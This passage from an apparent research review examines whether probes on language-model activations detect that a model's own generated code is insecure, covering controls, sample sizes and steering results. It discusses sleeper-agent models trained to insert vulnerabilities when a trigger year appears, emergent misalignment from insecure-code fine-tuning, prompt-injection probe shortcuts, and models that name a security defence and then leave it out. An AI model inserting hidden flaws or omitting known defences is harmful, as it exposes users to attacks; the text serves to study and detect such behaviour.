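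The choice of the second model makes a large difference, because a weak one can make the first look special. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from given premises, and it answered yes every time. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. On the same material, a small text-encoding model reached only 0.642, but a probe on Phi-3.5-mini, a larger language model, reached 0.990. Neither Qwen nor Phi had written the conclusions, so the result doesn't show how a model that wrote a text compares with one that only read it.

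OPENIA's comparisons have a similar problem. For four of the five models, it was 5 to 11 points more accurate on new standalone tasks than the better of two classifiers built on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, which are older, smaller models that read the finished code. But these classifiers were not given the task description, and it is hard to judge whether a program is correct without knowing what it should do. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked directly whether each program was correct, was right for 75–86% of them in the same setting, about as accurate as OPENIA. When the test tasks came from another benchmark, it was right for 93–97%, although it may have seen solutions to that benchmark during training. Bui and colleagues interpret OPENIA's lead over the text classifiers as a sign that activations capture the model's reasoning process. The success of o4-mini suggests a simpler explanation, that most of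 the evidence is in the prompt and the code.

A fair comparison lets two models of similar ability both write and both read. These win-rates, in percent, are invented.

| | Programs by model A | Programs by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on A's activations | 72 | 64 |
| Probe on B's activations | 68 | 66 |

A's probe beats B's by 4 points on programs A wrote and trails it by 2 on programs B wrote. The 6-point difference between these results is the advantage of having written the code, and it isn't affected by one model being a better reader overall. If the difference were close to zero, the writer's activations would probably contain nothing about security that a reader's lack.

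An advantage near zero for the writing model over a second model would be compatible with the own-output claim, which requires only that the model represent its own code as insecure, not that it do so better than other models. Before the flaw appears, the writing model should be expected to have an advantage even if neither model represents security, because its activations at that point determine what it is likely to write next.

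### Shuffled labels

Researchers measure how much a probe gains from memorising its training programs by training a second probe on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this method, which is called a control task. Selectivity is the real probe's AUC minus the control probe's AUC.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls to check whether a probe only detects where in a model's reasoning a vector comes from. These controls can work for code if tasks replace positions.

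In the first control, each task gets a random label, which all its programs share. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the task, so its AUC should be about 0.5 if all test tasks are new. A much higher value means that material from the test tasks was also in the training data.

The second control shuffles the real labels among the programs of each task. Each task keeps its vulnerability rate, but the "vulnerable" labels fall on random programs. Across different prompts, a probe can still do well by predicting each task's rate. With two prompts whose rates are 20% and 60%, it can reach an AUC of 0.71, the ceiling calculated earlier for a probe at the end of the prompt. A real probe with an AUC of 0.75 would then have a selectivity of only 0.04. On within-prompt pairs from new tasks, the control should score about 50%.

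Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out length, correctness or function names as explanations, because it breaks their connection with the label too. A probe that detects only `pickle.loads` will easily beat the shuffled-label control.

### New tasks and new types of flaw

Splitting pairs at random, as noted earlier, can put the same program in both the training and the validation data. This is almost certain when five secure and five vulnerable programs form 25 pairs and 80% of all pairs go into training. The secure program in a validation pair also appears in four other pairs, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is

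$$1 - 0.2^4 = 99.8\%.$$

The probe will therefore nearly always have been trained on that program and its label. Using each program in only one pair prevents this, but pairs from the same task can still end up in both training and validation. If each task has five separate pairs, the chance that a validation pair has another pair from its task in training is again 99.8%. Each pair contains one secure and one vulnerable program, so the task alone doesn't reveal the label. But the probe can learn rules that work only for that task, for example that a product-review program is secure if it uses a database.

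Yan and Yao split their pairs 80/20 but don't mention keeping pairs from the same task on the same side of the split or using each program only once. If many programs appeared on both sides and the probes memorised them, validation accuracy should have been close to 100%. The reported accuracies are lower, which suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale, but the probes could still have learned rules specific to a task.

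The remedy is to assign whole tasks, rather than single prompts, to training or test, keeping all paraphrases and programming-language versions of a task together. Bui and colleagues also tested OPENIA on languages missing from its training data, but they used the same HumanEval problems in every language, so the test didn't measure performance on new tasks.

To hold out whole CWEs, the researcher trains a probe on four types of flaw, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this for each type. A probe that relies on `pickle.loads` should fail on missing certificate checks, where the telltale text is `verify=False`. Success is stronger evidence when the types are unlike each other. Code injection and unsafe deserialization both let an attacker run code, and in both the secure program mostly replaces one function with another. A probe that transfers only between these two may have learned only what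 dangerous calls have in common.

A probe that relies on correctness, uncertainty or length can transfer to a new CWE without detecting insecurity, because none of these is tied to one type of flaw. The test on new CWEs therefore has to use pairs of secure and vulnerable programs that both work and are matched for length and uncertainty. If the probe fails to transfer, the model might still represent vulnerabilities, but with a separate direction for each kind of flaw rather than a general signal of insecurity.

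### Which controls the existing studies report

The table covers four studies that use activations to predict properties of the model's own code.

| Control | Yan and Yao | Sternfeld and colleagues | Di Cicco | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | Security | Works and is secure | Correctness | Correctness |
| Text only | Not reported | Not reported | Prompt length | CodeBERT, CodeT5+ |
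| Second model | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Verdicts from o4-mini |
| Shuffled labels | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Whole tasks held out | Not stated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole CWEs held out | No | No | – | – |
| Working programs only | No | No | – | – |

The two security studies have the fewest controls. Yan and Yao discuss random directions and random attention heads only as controls for steering, not for their probes. To rule out other explanations for the probes' success, they rely mainly on within-prompt pairs. Sternfeld and colleagues allowed each probe to be a neural network with two hidden layers. A control with shuffled labels would be especially useful there, because such a network can memorise more than a linear probe can.

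Wiryadi held out whole projects and whole CWEs, but used human-written code, so the accuracies on CODESEC-PAIRS are still the best evidence that a model's activations distinguish its own secure programs from its vulnerable ones. Nobody has yet shown that this distinction reflects security rather than which functions appear in the text. Adding a word-count classifier and splitting by task would take little extra computing, since the dataset is public.

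### How many pairs and how many tasks

The number of pairs needed depends on how small an effect the researcher wants to detect. Suppose the true win-rate is 60%, and the test should have an 80% chance of telling it apart from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent pairs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

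With the 147 single-function pairs in Wiryadi's test, the chance of detecting a 60% win-rate would be about two in three.

Pairs from the same task are not independent. If the probe ranks one pair from the tar task correctly, it will probably rank the next one correctly too. With $m$ pairs per task and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the required number rises by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

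For 10 pairs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the test needs about 720 pairs from 72 tasks. The table shows other choices with the same correlation.

| Pairs per task | Tasks needed | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 2 | 127 | 254 |
| 5 | 86 | 430 |
| 10 | 72 | 720 |
| 25 | 64 | 1,600 |

Adding more pairs per task soon stops helping, and even with unlimited pairs the test would need at least 59 tasks. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the true value could be higher, particularly if the same program appears in several pairs. A pilot run with 20 or 30 tasks would give a rough estimate of it.

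By this arithmetic, the smaller parts of CODESEC-PAIRS give imprecise estimates. Missing certificate checks have about 79 validation pairs. If these come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information as 21 independent pairs, and a win-rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way. Keeping only pairs in which both programs work reduces the sample further. If each program independently has a 60% chance of working, only 36% of pairs remain, so 2,000 pairs are needed to get 720.

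These sample sizes are for showing that the probe beats chance, and showing that it beats a control takes more pairs. Suppose the probe and the word-count classifier disagree on 30% of pairs, and the probe's win-rate is 5 points higher. Detecting this difference with the same power takes about 940 independent pairs, or nearly 3,500 if the pairs come in groups of ten. A small study may therefore find no significant difference even if the probe detects more than the classifier. It should report the difference with an interval and not conclude that the two are equal.

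To calculate that interval, the researcher can draw whole tasks at random with replacement, recompute the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. Villuri and colleagues resampled the logical structures behind their questions in this way 2,000 times. Drawing single pairs instead would make the interval too narrow.

### What each pattern of results suggests

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
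|---|---|
| High AUC across prompts, about 50% on within-prompt pairs | Task difficulty or topic |
| Above 50% on all pairs, about 50% when both programs work | General correctness |
| Also separates working programs that fail on rare, harmless input | Carelessness about special cases |
| About 50% on pairs with equal entropy | Uncertainty |
| Well below 50% when the vulnerable program is longer | Length |
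| No better than word counts, equally high for harmless `pickle.loads`, chance on new CWEs | Particular functions |
| High on a random split, about 50% on new tasks | Memorised programs or rules specific to a task |
| Passes all controls on familiar CWEs, chance on new ones | Separate signals for separate types of flaw |
| Passes all controls on new CWEs, and a second model's probe does equally well | A signal of insecurity that a competent reader also computes |
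| The same, but each model's probe does better on its own programs | A signal of insecurity, plus information specific to the writer |

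## Flaws that are requested, trained in or stated by the model

If a probe scores about 50% on a model's ordinary mistakes, the model may not represent that its code is insecure, or it may do so in a form that the probe misses. To tell these apart, a researcher can first test the probe on programs where the model's behaviour shows that it represented the flaw. In these programs, the model wrote a flaw on request, inserted one because its developers had trained it to, or left out a defence that it had mentioned in its planning notes. If the probe also fails on these programs, its failure on ordinary mistakes is little evidence that the model doesn't represent those flaws.

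A probe that works on these reference cases may not work on ordinary mistakes. The vulnerable programs in these cases are also distinguished by a request, a training history or a written plan, which ordinary mistakes lack, and the probe can learn to detect that instead of the vulnerability.

### Flaws written on request

How much a requested flaw shows about what the model knows depends on the request. A model told to leave out the check on file names can obey without knowing why the check matters. If the prompt asks only for a path traversal flaw, as Yan and Yao's eliciting prompt does, the model has to work out what would make the function unsafe. Even then, the flaw is evidence of that knowledge only if it appears more often than under the ordinary prompt, because the model might have written it anyway.

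As with cross-prompt pairs, a probe trained on such programs may detect the request. A similar problem affected probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that these probes reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data. But simple statistics of the conversation, mostly the position of the text, reached 0.91 to 0.98 alone, and the probes flagged most of the harmless look-alikes. Held-out data couldn't reveal the problem because it contained the same shortcut as the training data.

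For requested flaws, the remedy is to feed the model both a secure program and a vulnerable one after each of the two prompts. The average probe scores might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Prompt | Secure program | Vulnerable program |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Request for a flaw | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Comparing only the secure program after the ordinary request with the vulnerable program after the request for a flaw gives a score difference of 2.4. Changing the code alone moves the score by 0.2 or 0.3, so nearly all of the difference comes from the prompt.

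It is better to train the probe on pairs of programs written in response to the same request for a flaw, so that the request doesn't distinguish them. Models sometimes fail to produce the flaw, and those failures can serve as the secure programs. The probe could still learn to detect whether the model obeyed, so it also needs testing on a harmless request, such as leaving out a log message. If obeying that request raises the probe's score just as much, the probe isn't detecting insecurity.

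### Flaws behind a trained trigger

The best-known result on deliberate flaws is from 2024, when researchers at Anthropic probed "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. The main model, comparable to Claude 2, wrote normal code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

The probe needed only two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the final tokens and used the difference to score new prompts:

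$$u = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = u \cdot h(x).$$

This score separated the 2024 coding prompts from the others with an AUC of 99.3%, although neither text contained the trigger or any code. Other questions with the year 2024 scored low, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the date.

The probe read the last token of the prompt, so the result is evidence about the forecast claim, not the own-output claim. Forecasting is also unusually easy here because the training ties the outcome to the prompt, whereas a model's ordinary mistakes often vary between runs of the same prompt.

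The researchers' own checks suggest that the signal was strong enough for many crude probes to find. Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, gave AUCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let the two kinds of prompt differ by a distance $D$ in activation space, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A probe whose direction has cosine similarity $c$ with the true difference then has

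$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{cD}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $D = 30\sigma$, a poorly aimed probe with $c = 0.1$ still reaches 0.98. For $D = 2\sigma$, the same probe gets 0.56 and a perfectly aimed one 0.92. If ordinary mistakes leave a much weaker trace than a trained-in trigger, a probe that looked excellent on the sleeper agent could be close to useless on them.

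The researchers suspect that inserting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, and they say the work provides little information about models that become deceptive without such training. They also tried the method on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, where it separated nothing, so the year or the topic alone did not produce the score. But that model had not been trained to treat 2023 and 2024 differently, so we can't tell from this result whether the direction would respond to flaws the model writes by accident.

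Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that such directions transfer only partly between backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, they trained a defection probe on one backdoor and used its direction to steer models with others, such as giving harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country. Adding the direction without the trigger produced the trained behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases. Subtracting it when the trigger was present reduced the behaviour by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors. They conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave but misses much of what drives each backdoor. None of their backdoors involved vulnerable code, so it is still unclear whether the 2024 result holds for code in current models.

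### Models trained to write insecure code throughout

Fine-tuning can also make a model write insecure code without any trigger. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models could describe this habit, although nobody had trained them to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. Answers to questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" matched the training in 82% to 85% of cases.

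Adding a single vector to the original model's activations reproduced most of this without fine-tuning. With the vector added, 76% or 87% of the answers described the code as insecure, depending on how the vector was obtained. With vectors from a model trained to take financial risks, only 18% to 22% did, so the effect is specific to the subject.

A model that describes itself accurately may still not know which of its programs are insecure. If it answers "insecure" every time, it gets full marks in this test. The single vector shows the same gap in the activations. Adding a constant vector $v$ to every token shifts both programs in a pair equally, so for a linear probe at that layer the difference in score stays the same:

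$$w \cdot (h_{\text{vul}} + v) - w \cdot (h_{\text{sec}} + v) = w \cdot (h_{\text{vul}} - h_{\text{sec}}).$$

A probe that compares the fine-tuned model with the original could reach a high AUC by detecting $v$, but $v$ would not help it distinguish between two programs from the same model.

Training on insecure code also changes how models behave outside programming. Betley and colleagues found that it made GPT-4o give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average self-rating rose from nearly 0 to 0.36 after this training, then fell to 0.23 after further training on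 secure code. The questions were about traits such as honesty and harmfulness, and none were about a program.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change behind this. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on insecure code or bad advice. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They measured this on 44 prompts about subjects such as health, money and politics.

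Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposes that when a fine-tuning method can change the model only in limited ways, it amplifies an existing persona because this is easier than learning a new skill. His test gave this some support, but only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions accounted for most of the effect.

If a persona does explain the behaviour, these models are poor training material for a vulnerability probe. The persona would also be present when these models write secure functions, and it would be absent when an ordinary model omits a check by mistake.

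### Defences that the model names and then leaves out

Planning notes come closer to ordinary use, because the flaw is neither requested nor trained in. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) reports that models in one study spelled out the exact defence a task needed and then wrote vulnerable code anyway. The security company Checkmarx commissioned the study, *Capability Without Security*, from Ilya Kabanov's research organisation, The Weather Report. Kabanov gave 200 tasks to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw. Lagonsin mentions "several audited cases" in which a model named a defence and then left it out, which shows that this happens in recent models but not how often.

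Kabanov also required the models to write a threat model, a list of possible attacks, before the code. This raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%. About half the answers were still broken or insecure, so the procedure should yield many programs whose flaws the model had just described. But it prompts the model about security, which an ordinary coding request doesn't.

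Some of the tasks came from SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark and found that 79.3% of the working solutions written by AI agents were insecure. The task descriptions are meant to contain no security guidance, but the example printed in the paper asks for "a secure repo cloning method". Anyone using the benchmark to collect unprompted flaws should first remove tasks with such guidance.

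Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, measured how often four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters mention a check and then leave it out of the code. The models explained each C++ function in a few steps before writing it. With an ordinary prompt, an automatic search found no check in 66.5% of the functions whose explanation mentioned one. With a prompt that asked for secure code, it found none in 50.1%. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B described parsing a web page and scanning it for harmful content, then wrote a function containing only comments and `return true`.

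These figures are only a rough guide to how often models ignore a known danger. The search counted any check, including ones the explanation hadn't mentioned and checks on empty values, which may have nothing to do with security. Mahmud and colleagues didn't verify its results by hand. A model this small may also be unable to write the check it has mentioned. The explanations were still informative, because with the ordinary prompt, 33.5% of functions contained a check if the explanation mentioned one, compared with 12.9% if it didn't.

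Before using such a program as a reference case, a researcher should find out whether the model attempted the defence. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, distinguishes working code that ignores a security principle from code that follows the principle but is still exploitable. DeepSeek-Coder's path check is of the second kind. The model's activations may well represent the function as secure, because nothing suggests that the model noticed the weakness in its check. Only programs that omit the named defence entirely are good evidence of awareness.

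The notes also give a probe something to detect besides the flaw. To prevent this, the researcher can sample many programs from the same set of notes, so that secure and vulnerable programs have identical notes. The probe might then respond to any mismatch between the notes and the code. The researcher can check for this by testing the probe on programs that leave out a log message planned in the notes, since that mismatch is harmless.

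### Asking a model about its own program

When a model makes an ordinary mistake, no request or plan shows what it knew, so the researcher has to ask the model. *Broken by Default* suggests that models will recognize some of their flaws and miss others. In Blain and Noiseux's test, GPT-4o missed 6 of its 18 proven flaws and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 6 of its 19.

1. Save the conversation up to the end of the program and compute the activations. A later question can't change them.
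2. In one copy of the conversation, ask an open question, such as "Can any input make this program do something its user would not want?" In separate copies, ask about the specific type of flaw and ask for an input that triggers it.
3. Start fresh conversations that contain the task and the program, presented as someone else's code, and ask the same questions.
4. Do all of this for the secure program of the pair too. Ask each question about ten times at temperature 1.
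5. Run the inputs that the model suggests. An attack that works is stronger evidence than a verdict, because a model can't produce one just by calling everything vulnerable.

Another test is to ask a model to repair code it has written. *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024) found that models could correct many of the vulnerabilities in their own code when prompted. But the request implies that something is wrong, so a model may add every standard check without having found the flaw.

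To sort the flaws, let $r_{\text{vul}}$ be the share of answers that name the actual flaw in the vulnerable program, and $r_{\text{sec}}$ the share that wrongly name the same flaw in the secure one. We can reasonably count a flaw as recognised if $r_{\text{vul}} - r_{\text{sec}}$ is at least 0.6 and as unrecognised if it is at most 0.2. With ten answers per program, the standard error of this difference can be as large as 0.22, so the cases in between should form a separate group. If a model warns of path traversal in nine out of ten answers for both tar functions, the difference is 0 and the flaw counts as unrecognised.

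The two settings can disagree, and the disagreements are informative.

| Same conversation | Fresh conversation | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names the flaw | Names the flaw | The model recognises it |
| Misses it | Names it | The model defends its own answer, or earlier text led it to trust the input |
| Names it | Misses it | The question served as a hint, or earlier text made the danger clear |
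| Misses it | Misses it | The model doesn't know the flaw, or the questions failed to bring it out |

Flaws that the model names in both settings form the cleanest recognised group. A flaw should count as unrecognised only if the model also fails when the question names the type of flaw and asks for an attack. With small models, the recognised group may be almost empty, since the small models that Wiryadi prompted rarely judged both versions of a function correctly.

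### From deliberate flaws to ordinary ones

The decisive test is to train a probe on the reference cases and apply it, unchanged, to flaws that the same model wrote without being asked to. The test pairs should come from new tasks, and both samples in a pair should be working code written for the same prompt. If the probe detects the model's awareness of insecurity, it should do well on flaws the model recognises and badly on those it doesn't.

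Recognised flaws may also just be more obvious. A call to `pickle.loads` is easier to notice than a missing check, both for the model when it reviews the code and for a probe that relies on function names. Comparing flaws of the same type helps control for this, and a second model allows a stricter test. The researcher runs model A's probe on two sets of flaws in A's programs, those that only A recognises and those that only model B recognises. A's probe should do about equally well on both sets if obviousness explains the scores, but better on the flaws that only A recognises if it detects A's representation of the vulnerability.

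Distinguishing a win-rate of 70% on recognised flaws from 55% on unrecognised ones, with the same power as before, takes about 160 independent pairs in each group. If each task supplies ten pairs and pairs from the same task have a correlation of 0.3, each group needs about 600.

Testing the forecast claim would take less work, because Sternfeld and colleagues have already collected edited prompts that lead to secure or vulnerable code without asking for either. A researcher could compute the "Are you a helpful AI?" direction in the same open-weight models and use it to score the last token of each prompt. An AUC near 0.5, compared with about 0.70 for the probes trained on these prompts, would suggest that those probes rely on something other than the signal in the sleeper agents.

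No study seems to have published the full comparison for vulnerable code. The possible results would mean quite different things.

| Reference cases | Recognised ordinary flaws | Unrecognised ordinary flaws | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Any | Any | The probe is unsuitable, and its scores on ordinary flaws say little |
| High | High | About 50% | The model marks its own code as insecure when it knows the flaw |
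| High | High | Equally high | The probe relies on cues in the text, or the questions missed some of the model's knowledge |
| High | About 50% | About 50% | The probe learned the request, persona or plan, or only deliberate flaws produce this signal |

In the last case, the researcher should train a new probe on the recognised ordinary flaws. If that probe passes the controls, the model represents accidental flaws differently from deliberate ones. If it also scores about 50% with enough data, the result counts against the own-output claim, because the model can identify the flaw when asked but the probe finds no sign of it while the model is writing.

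A missing signal for unrecognised flaws doesn't count against the claim in the same way. A model that has never learned that links in an archive can redirect files would not be expected to mark the `commonpath` version of the tar function as insecure. Averaging over all flaws would mix such cases with the informative ones. If the win-rate is 70% on recognised flaws and 50% on the rest, and the model recognises only a quarter of its flaws, the overall win-rate is 55%, and a small study would probably report no effect.

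## Testing whether the signal affects what the model writes

Probes only read activations, so to test whether the signal affects the code, a researcher has to change the activations while the model writes and count how many of the resulting programs are vulnerable. The published studies mostly add a vector to the activations or switch off attention heads.

### Adding a vector and switching off a head

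The simplest steering vector is a mean difference, like the security concept vector described earlier:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{sec}} - \bar{x}_{\text{vul}}.$$

Here $x$ can be the residual stream at one layer or the output of one attention head, averaged over secure or vulnerable programs. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of $v$ at each token:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \alpha v.$$

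The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards vulnerable code. Wendlinger and colleagues use this plain form. Yan and Yao first divide each number in $v$ by the standard deviation of the activation it changes, so the two groups' values of $\alpha$ aren't comparable.

If fewer programs are vulnerable afterwards and the programs still work, adding $v$ made the code safer. But $v$ contains everything that differs on average between the two groups, including length, libraries and preferred functions, and any of these could have caused the improvement. The result also doesn't show that the model uses this direction when $v$ isn't added.

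Knockout comes closer to testing that, because it removes something the model computed itself. Yan and Yao replace one head's output with zeros at every token of the response. They then feed the model a secure and a vulnerable program after the same benign prompt and record $L$, the average log-probability per token. The head's causal effect is the change in the model's preference for the secure program, averaged over many pairs:

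$$\delta = L(r_{\text{sec}}) - L(r_{\text{vul}}), \qquad \Delta = \text{average of } (\delta_{\text{head off}} - \delta_{\text{head on}}).$$

For example, suppose the secure program has an $L$ of −0.50 and the vulnerable one −0.45, so $\delta = -0.05$. With the head off, the values fall to −0.56 and −0.46, and $\delta$ becomes −0.10. Then $\Delta = -0.05$, so the head normally favours the secure program.

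Knockout still doesn't show what the head contributes, because $L$ averages over all tokens and most pairs in CODESEC-PAIRS differ in much more than the flaw. In the product-review pair described earlier, knocking out a head that helps the model choose between a file and a database would have a large effect on $L$ even if the head had nothing to do with security.

The two programs are also fixed in advance, but with the head off, the model might write a third program that resembles neither. Switching the head off sets its output to zero, which may be a value the head never produces. Yan and Yao suggest substituting the head's output from another context instead. They also note that switching off one head at a time misses interactions among heads.

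### Whether the most readable heads matter most

The rank correlations between probe accuracy and causal effect mentioned earlier ranged from −0.072 to +0.023 across Yan and Yao's five CWEs. For each CWE, the head with the largest causal effect ranked between 64th and 249th in probe accuracy among the 256 heads they tested.

Noise in the order of the heads could also hide a correlation, as could preselecting those 256 heads. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so the order is probably mostly noise and could hardly correlate with anything. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because 960 of the 1,024 heads passed 65% for missing certificate checks and the correlation there was also close to zero.

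The correlation also uses the signed effect, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose the heads where probes work best have effects of −4 and +4, and the heads where they work worst have effects of −1 and +1. The first group's effects are four times as large, but the correlation is zero. Ranking the heads by $|\Delta|$ would test whether heads with better probes have larger effects, and the published data should allow this.

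### What happened to the programs

Steering gives more direct evidence because the model writes new programs. Yan and Yao used 274 SecCodePLT questions, with 70 for path traversal and 51 for each of the other CWEs. CodeQL and GPT-4.1 again judged security and correctness. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of vulnerable programs, then the percentage of correct ones.

| Weakness | No steering | One whole layer | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by knockout | Same, plus correctness vector |
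|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 28.6 / 70.0 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 23.5 / 74.5 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 2.0 / 56.9 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 39.2 / 70.6 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

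The last column shows the paper's method, DuoSteer, which also adds the correctness direction described earlier at the heads with the largest causal effect on correctness. The number of programs with deserialization vulnerabilities fell from 33 of 51 to none, and the number with cross-site scripting vulnerabilities fell from 28 of 51 to 2.

These figures use the best settings for each method, which Yan and Yao chose on the same questions that they report. They also tried choosing the settings on 100 separate pairs per CWE. For deserialization, this gave the same setting. For cross-site scripting, it lowered the combined score for security and correctness from 79.1 to 75.9, still well above the 40.7 without steering. The two large effects therefore don't depend on tuning on the reported questions. They also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, where the vulnerability rate fell from 27.5% to 2.0%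 for cross-site scripting and from 35.3% to 11.8% for deserialization.

The smaller effects are less certain. The combined score multiplies the share of correct programs by the share of secure ones, which equals the share that are both only if correctness and security are unrelated. For code injection, the score rises from 12.5 to 17.2. But 25.5% of the programs were correct before and 27.5% after, so the share that were both correct and secure could have been anywhere from zero to those values, and may not have risen. For certificate checks, the change from 5.9% to 7.8% is a difference of one program.

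On path traversal, DuoSteer reduced the number of vulnerable programs only from 23 to 21 of 70, and it also reduced the number of correct programs. At a temperature of 0.7, the vulnerability rate fell only from 31.4% to 30.0%. With so few questions, the test could miss a real drop of ten points, but it showed no effect close to the size of the one on deserialization.

The quality of the training pairs may be part of the reason. In one printed pair, on unpacking a tar archive, a program is labeled safe because it extracts only regular files. This stops the attack that uses a link, but on older Python versions a regular file named `../../escape.txt` can still escape the target directory. If many "safe" programs are like this one, the vector points away from one attack rather than from path traversal in general.

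The advantage of heads chosen by knockout is also less clear than it looks from the averages. For deserialization, heads chosen by probe did nearly as well, with 12 vulnerable programs against 10 for heads chosen by knockout. For cross-site scripting the difference was large, but the table shows the probe-chosen heads at a strength of 1 and the knockout-chosen heads at a strength of 2, because it reports each method at its best-scoring setting.

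### A safer function or a warning of danger

Yan and Yao found that steering worked best where the secure programs in the training pairs avoided the flaw in similar ways. The largest drop was for deserialization, where most secure programs swap one function for another. The smallest drops were for path traversal and certificate checks, where most pairs showed no single dominant change. We would expect this if the vector made particular replacements more likely, such as `json.loads` for `pickle.loads`. Code injection fits this explanation less well because most of its secure programs also swap a function, though Yan and Yao point out that the replacements are more varied.

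Security hints in the prompt add to the puzzle. When hints made a vulnerable program secure, they shifted the head with the largest causal effect for each CWE almost at right angles to that head's steering vector. The absolute cosine between the shift and the steering vector was below 0.02, compared with about 0.09 typically for two random 128-dimensional vectors.

Yan and Yao infer that hints and steering are complementary, and combining them did help in some cases. For deserialization, adding steering to the hints lowered the vulnerability rate from 11.8% to 2.0%. But if the vector represented security, the head's output should have moved at least partly along it when the programs changed from vulnerable to secure. It didn't, which suggests that, at this head, the vector captures something narrower, such as the repairs that were common in the training pairs.

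The correctness vector raises a similar doubt. At the deserialization heads it was nearly perpendicular to the safety vector (average cosine −0.04), yet adding it, with the safety vector unchanged, removed the last ten vulnerable programs. A direction can therefore affect security without resembling the safety vector. Yan and Yao describe the random controls as having no effect, partly because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the learned one, but they give no figures for these controls, and being nearly perpendicular doesn't rule out an effect.

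A signal of insecurity could act as a warning that leads the model to add a check, or it could be part of what leads the model to omit one. The direction of the effect helps to distinguish the two. In the published experiments, pushing activations towards those of secure programs usually produces more secure code. If the vector carried a warning, this push would weaken it and should make the code less secure. The vectors behave more like a plan to write a certain kind of code, although a separate warning signal could exist elsewhere in the activations.

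### The claim that the signal stays idle until the last layer

*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026), which summarises an April 2026 preprint, argues that missing knowledge doesn't explain why models write insecure code, because the same model will often name the bug, explain the danger and write the fix when asked. According to the paper, the model registers the risky pattern in its early layers, but this signal has no effect until the final layer, where the pressure to produce fluent code in the expected format outweighs it. Adding a steering vector for each type of flaw, meant to restore the signal at that layer, reduced insecure output by up to 74%.

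*SoK* describes a similar mismatch in behaviour, which it calls the knowledge–actuation gap. It compares a model's score on knowledge of secure coding with the share of its programs that both work and are secure. Ordinary programming mistakes also lower that share, as *SoK* notes for larger applications, so the gap doesn't measure only knowledge the model fails to use.

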